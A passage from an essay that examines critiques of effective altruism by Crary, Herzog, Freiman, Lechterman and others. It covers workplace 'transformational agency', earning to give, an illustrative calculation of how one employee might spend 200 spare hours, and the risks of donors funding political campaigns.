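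Crary's argument begins with the detached standpoint that effective altruists take when they compare ways of doing good, which some of them call the point of view of the universe. She draws on Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, who worked in Oxford in the mid-twentieth century, for the idea that values are real features of the world that only someone with the right sensitivity can recognise. Humiliation may be an example, since a complete record of what a manager said to an employee, and of what happened afterwards, might not show that the manager had humiliated anyone. If social life is full of such facts, a detached observer can't describe it properly, let alone rank ways of changing it. Effective altruists would then favour simple interventions because their method looks plausible only for those, and better measurement would not help.

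Crary tested the argument on Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities by the movement's principles. At least eight of the nine organisations it recommended for 2019 worked on farmed animals. Six of those eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, and two sought structural change. The evaluator said it was more confident about the short-term effects of welfare reforms than about the long-term effects of changing the system. Crary thought this approach undervalued groups such as the vegan organisations that work through churches and local markets in Black and Brown neighbourhoods of the United States.

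The ratings do favor what is easy to measure, but Gabriel had described that problem without Crary's theory of value, and an evaluator could reduce it by learning to assess slower work. Crary also grants that welfare reforms might either hasten the end of factory farming or help it survive. That is a question about consequences, which effective altruists would also want to answer.

Crary cites Herzog as an ally, and both think the image of economic man helps reproduce the suffering effective altruists want to relieve. But Herzog did not reject judging by outcomes, and in 2015 she recommended looking at institutions as Adam Smith's impartial spectator would. The spectator feels sympathy, which makes him less remote than the point of view of the universe, but he has no personal stake. Crary, by contrast, thinks a just view of society has to start from the suffering of the people it marginalises.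 Herzog could accept Crary's complaint about the animal charities without accepting the philosophy behind it.

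## What does Herzog ask individuals to do instead?

Herzog asked people to start with the institutions they already belong to, where they have local knowledge. A nurse, for example, may know which hospital rule harms patients when no outside donor does. Herzog's post on Justice Everywhere focused mainly on jobs because she thought people see themselves as moral agents at home, but many feel powerless at work. Economic textbooks, in her view, encourage the idea that a jobholder only has to obey orders and earn money. She replied that people remain moral and political agents in every role, so the duty to repair the ship "plank by plank" also applies at work.

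In the comments, Herzog distinguished "buying" change elsewhere, by supporting charities and campaign groups, from starting at home with the injustices of the system one is part of. She wanted people to do both. She wrote that because power today is scattered, reformers inside an organisation need supporters outside it, for example to get a large corporation to adopt greener policies. She also planned to write about people who had become "transformational agents" where they worked.

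Three years later she developed the idea at book length. Herzog (2018), in *Reclaiming the System*, asks whether employees are only cogs in a machine, and uses case studies to examine how organisations work. Three features matter most:

- **Rules:** A rule that suits ordinary cases can do harm in an unusual one.
- **Divided knowledge:** The engineer who notices a fault may have no power to fix it, while the manager who could fix it never hears of it.
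- **Culture:** Colleagues may treat someone who raises a problem as helpful or as disloyal.

Herzog asks individuals to exercise "transformational agency", which means engaging critically and creatively with their roles while staying committed to basic moral norms. An employee who does this stays in the job but does not follow every order. The last part of the book discusses the political and institutional changes that would fit organisations into a just society, so Herzog does not rely on employees' courage alone.

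The publisher's summary of the book does not mention effective altruism. The book is linked to Herzog's critique by the idea of the transformational agent, which she had already raised with readers in 2015. It is therefore better evidence of what she wanted people to do at work than of her later view of effective altruism.

### Banking and donations

One reader, Jakob Olofsson, suggested that effective altruism owed much of its appeal to a trivial idea, that people who give should give as efficiently as possible. Herzog doubted that effective altruists would limit themselves to that claim, since many people had already made it. One of the claims that had upset her most was that graduates should go into investment banking to donate their pay. She complained that nobody had at first asked whether the work was socially useful or harmful, but added that some effective altruists had since qualified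 the advice.

When MacAskill calculates the good done by a financier who donates, he leaves out what the financier does at work. An effective altruist can include this and subtract any harm the bank does. Herzog wanted more, because she thought people who work in a bank share responsibility for changing it. MacAskill's own practice of asking who would otherwise have taken the job partly supports her. If the next candidate would have left a harmful practice alone, a banker who ends it does good beyond the donation.

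Herzog asked donors to favour groups that help to build institutions, but this rule was hard to apply. When a reader asked which activists in poor countries to support, she wished she had a clear answer. She said she was a big fan of Amnesty International, which campaigns for human rights, and Transparency International, which campaigns against corruption. Both fit her rule, but they are large international organisations, and the reader had asked about activists in poor countries. Herzog also offered no way to tell whether either would use the money better than another group.

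### An employee with 200 spare hours

Her advice can be compared with earning to give in a simple case. Every number in it is invented.

An employee of a large company has 200 spare hours this year. If she works overtime at $50 an hour after tax, she can give $10,000 to a climate charity that prevents a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions for every $10, or 1,000 tonnes in total. She could instead use the hours to organise her colleagues to press the company to switch to clean electricity, which would cut its emissions by 20,000 tonnes a year. If the company would otherwise have switched five years later, success would prevent 100,000 tonnes.

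The campaign is the better choice if her hours raise its chance of success by more than 1,000 ÷ 100,000, or one percentage point. She may make less difference to a campaign that will probably win than to a long shot.

| Chance of success without her | Chance with her | Expected result of her 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60.2% | 200 tonnes |
| 5% | 8% | 3,000 tonnes |

She should donate in the first case and campaign in the second. The answer also depends on how soon the company would have switched anyway. If it would have switched a year later, a successful campaign prevents only 20,000 tonnes, so the threshold rises to five percentage points and even the long shot prevents only 600 tonnes on average. Doubts about the charity favor campaigning. If there is an even chance that the charity achieves nothing, the donation prevents 500 tonnes on average and the original threshold falls to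 half a point.

Local knowledge can make a large difference here. An employee who knows when the electricity contract expires and which director is wavering may improve the odds by several percentage points, even if an outsider who spent the same 200 hours could not improve them at all.

Herzog would say that the calculation leaves out the employee's ordinary working hours. If the employee negotiates the electricity contract, she is responsible for what she signs, however she spends her evenings. The calculation also treats the two options as competing, although a campaign group that relies on donations might help the employees win. And it assigns no value to a failed campaign, although the colleagues who took part may trust each other more and find the next attempt easier.

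Herzog accepted that most of this could go into a consequentialist calculation, but she thought that change often requires people who behave in a principled, even "rigorously moralistic" way. This view has some merit, because an employer can wait out a campaigner who will return to overtime once her odds drop below one point. Still, a campaigner who never checks her odds could waste years in which she might have done some good elsewhere.

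### Is aid justified while reform is unlikely?

In the comments, the philosopher Anca Gheaus asked Herzog about groups like Médecins Sans Frontières, which sends medical teams to wars and epidemics but may do nothing to change institutions. Gheaus thought people could justifiably give such groups priority as long as too few others were acting together to make reform very likely. Herzog answered that a mixed approach seemed "eminently plausible", which gives emergency aid a place but does not say whether aid or reform should come first. She could have challenged Gheaus's condition. Reform need not be very likely to be worth supporting, as the long shot above shows, and it will never begin if everyone waits until it is.

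Berkey defended aid with a comparison from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who argued that it would be odd to blame a doctor treating the victims of a war for not working on the causes of war instead. Berkey argued that respect for poor people likewise cannot require us to choose efforts that will probably fail over help that works.

Berkey added that the two kinds of help usually reach different people. Global reforms take a long time, especially when those who profit from injustice resist them. Someone who moves money from bed nets to reform therefore withholds a near-certain benefit from people who are poor today, for a small chance of helping others later. He left open whether this could be justified, but he denied that respect for today's poor could require it.

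This is a good answer to anyone who thinks aid insults the people it helps. It does not address Herzog's main reason for reform, which is that we take part in the institutions that do the harm. If McMahan's doctor worked for the army that started the war, he should still treat the wounded, but he would also have reason to object to the army's conduct.

The point about later people is also awkward for effective altruists, as Lechterman (2020) explains in *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem*, because they generally hold that future lives matter as much as present ones. Good institutions tend to sustain themselves, so a successful reform could help successive generations, and the expected value of attempting it could exceed that of aid even if it were unlikely to succeed. Lechterman cites China's agricultural reforms, which he credits with lifting some 800 million people out of poverty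 since the early 1980s. This example shows how much a reform can achieve, but it is weak evidence about what a donor can achieve, since China's own government carried out the reforms.

Berkey noted that effective altruists already fund work on existential risks despite its low chance of success, and said they should be equally open to reforms with a small chance of a very large benefit. He also asked why critics who favour unlikely reforms should dismiss work on existential risks.

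### Freiman's lake

The philosopher Christopher Freiman thinks working for such reforms is usually a poor use of an individual's time. In *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* (2025), he quotes Herzog on "capitalism-gone-wild" and replies with a thought experiment. Hundreds of children are drowning in an enormous lake, and a volunteer can either help build a fence around it or serve as a lifeguard. One more builder will make no difference, because there are already enough or far too few, but one more lifeguard will save several children. Freiman concludes that the volunteer should spend every hour as a lifeguard. If he is right, even moderate critics, who ask people to devote only part of their giving to root causes, are asking them to do something wrong.

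The conclusion follows if the volunteer knows that her work on the fence is useless, but people seldom know this. In the example of the 200 hours, one percentage point was enough to make the campaign worthwhile, while Freiman sets the figure at zero. He allows in a note that someone could have good reason to join a revolution near its tipping point, but thinks people are rarely in that position. This is plausible for revolutions but much less so for a firm or a school, where a handful of people can sometimes change a policy. Herzog wanted people to begin in places like these.

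Herzog asks for lower emissions, greater awareness and changes in workplaces. Freiman nonetheless groups her with critics who want "revolutionary anti-capitalist action", which he dismisses as hopeless. Lechterman says that few if any of the critics wanted to abolish markets or private property. Freiman himself favours some institutional reforms. He recommends more public money for pandemic prevention because the problem is large and neglected, and governments know some of the steps to take.

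For donors who hesitate to act before others do, he suggests a conditional pledge. Each donor promises $5,000 to an immigration campaign, and the organisers collect the money only if pledges reach $10 million. If they don't, each donor owes nothing and receives a $200 bonus, so even someone who expects the appeal to fail has a reason to sign. Employees could use part of the idea by agreeing to publish an open letter only once 500 colleagues have signed it. This approach works best when people know how much support they need, and somebody has to pay for the bonuses.

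The most important limit on Freiman's argument is that he defends effective altruism only as an account of beneficence, the duty to help others, and leaves aside any duty to avoid complicity in unjust institutions. Herzog's claims about work rest largely on the duty to avoid complicity. If the volunteer's employer had taken down the old fence, she would, unlike the other lifeguards, have a reason to object at work, even if she should still spend her free time saving children.

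### Duties that come with a role

The philosophers Olga Lenczewska and Kate Yuan defend a duty of this kind in *Global Poverty, Structural Change, and Role-Ideals*. They start from Thomas Pogge's argument that affluent people help to sustain a global order that benefits them and harms the poor. They infer that affluent people must work to change that order, since declining to take part would leave it in place. To explain what this involves, they adapt the philosopher Robin Zheng's Role-Ideal Model. It holds that people are responsible for structural injustice through their social roles, such as teacher, parent, employer or consumer, and should try to live up to the ideal version of each. That can mean going against what others expect of the role.

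Lenczewska and Yuan offer this as a reply to two of Berkey's complaints. The first was that a focus on institutions demands too little of well-off people, because they can vote, attend a rally and spend the rest of their money on themselves. In a footnote, Berkey credits Herzog alone among the critics with explicitly recognising a point, most likely that taking institutions seriously demands a great deal of individuals. In the 2016 version, which Nonprofit Quarterly reprinted, Herzog wrote that her approach "can be very demanding". Lenczewska and Yuan agree, because the duties that come with every role extend well beyond politics.

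Berkey's second complaint was that critics rarely say what any particular person must do. Lenczewska and Yuan describe an employer who treats her staff fairly and openly, and whose example influences others. Zheng had written that transformation requires pressure throughout the system. Lenczewska and Yuan think a person should act even if nobody else does, and that part of the duty is to encourage others to join.

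Lenczewska and Yuan can promise that everyone can contribute because they count any lasting change in how a group shares resources or power as structural, however small. A fair pay policy at one firm qualifies, though it may do nothing for the global poor. The model also leaves open which version of a role is ideal. A banker might sincerely believe that the ideal banker makes as much money as possible for clients. To narrow the choice, they turn to Rawls's account of moral development, in which children first obey adults they trust, then learn to cooperate within groups, and may later act on principles that treat everyone as free and equal. This rules out some ideals, but they accept that several will usually remain, so the employee with 200 hours would still have to decide how to divide them.

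### When donors pay for politics

Lechterman thinks critics have underestimated the risks of moving money from aid to campaigns. One risk is that donors will pick campaigns with measurable results. Singer praised an Oxfam campaign that persuaded Ghana's government to spend oil revenue on small farmers, and estimated a return of 580 per cent in one year. Lechterman replies that Oxfam could win only because it had spent decades building its reputation, expertise and local partnerships. Donors who judged every campaign by its return would not have paid for that. Lechterman cites the political scientist Steven Teles, who argued that American conservatives gained an advantage because their funders built organisations for the long term while liberal funders concentrated on measurement. Herzog's "ties of solidarity" also take years to form, and a donor seeking quick results could easily overlook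 them.

The other risk is that rich donors will drown out everyone else. For nearly two decades, foundations including those of the Gates, Broad and Walton families promoted market-style reforms of American public schools, although surveys found that ordinary people supported them much less than the wealthy did. The problem is worse abroad, where the people affected by a reform may have the least money to spend on influencing the debate. This risk applies directly to "buying" change elsewhere and gives Herzog another reason to start at home. Reformers there are more likely to live with the results, although a senior manager still has more say than a cleaner.

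One of Lechterman's remedies is close to Herzog's rule for donations. Donors could pay for poor people to organise and let them choose their demands. He mentions Slum Dwellers International as a possible model. He also warns that foreign money can make a movement look illegitimate, and that local elites can take it over. He cites a World Bank report that drew on nearly 500 studies of development projects involving local people. Lechterman suggests that effective altruists could use their skills to find out which kinds of organising succeed, if they are willing to wait longer for results and judge progress differently.
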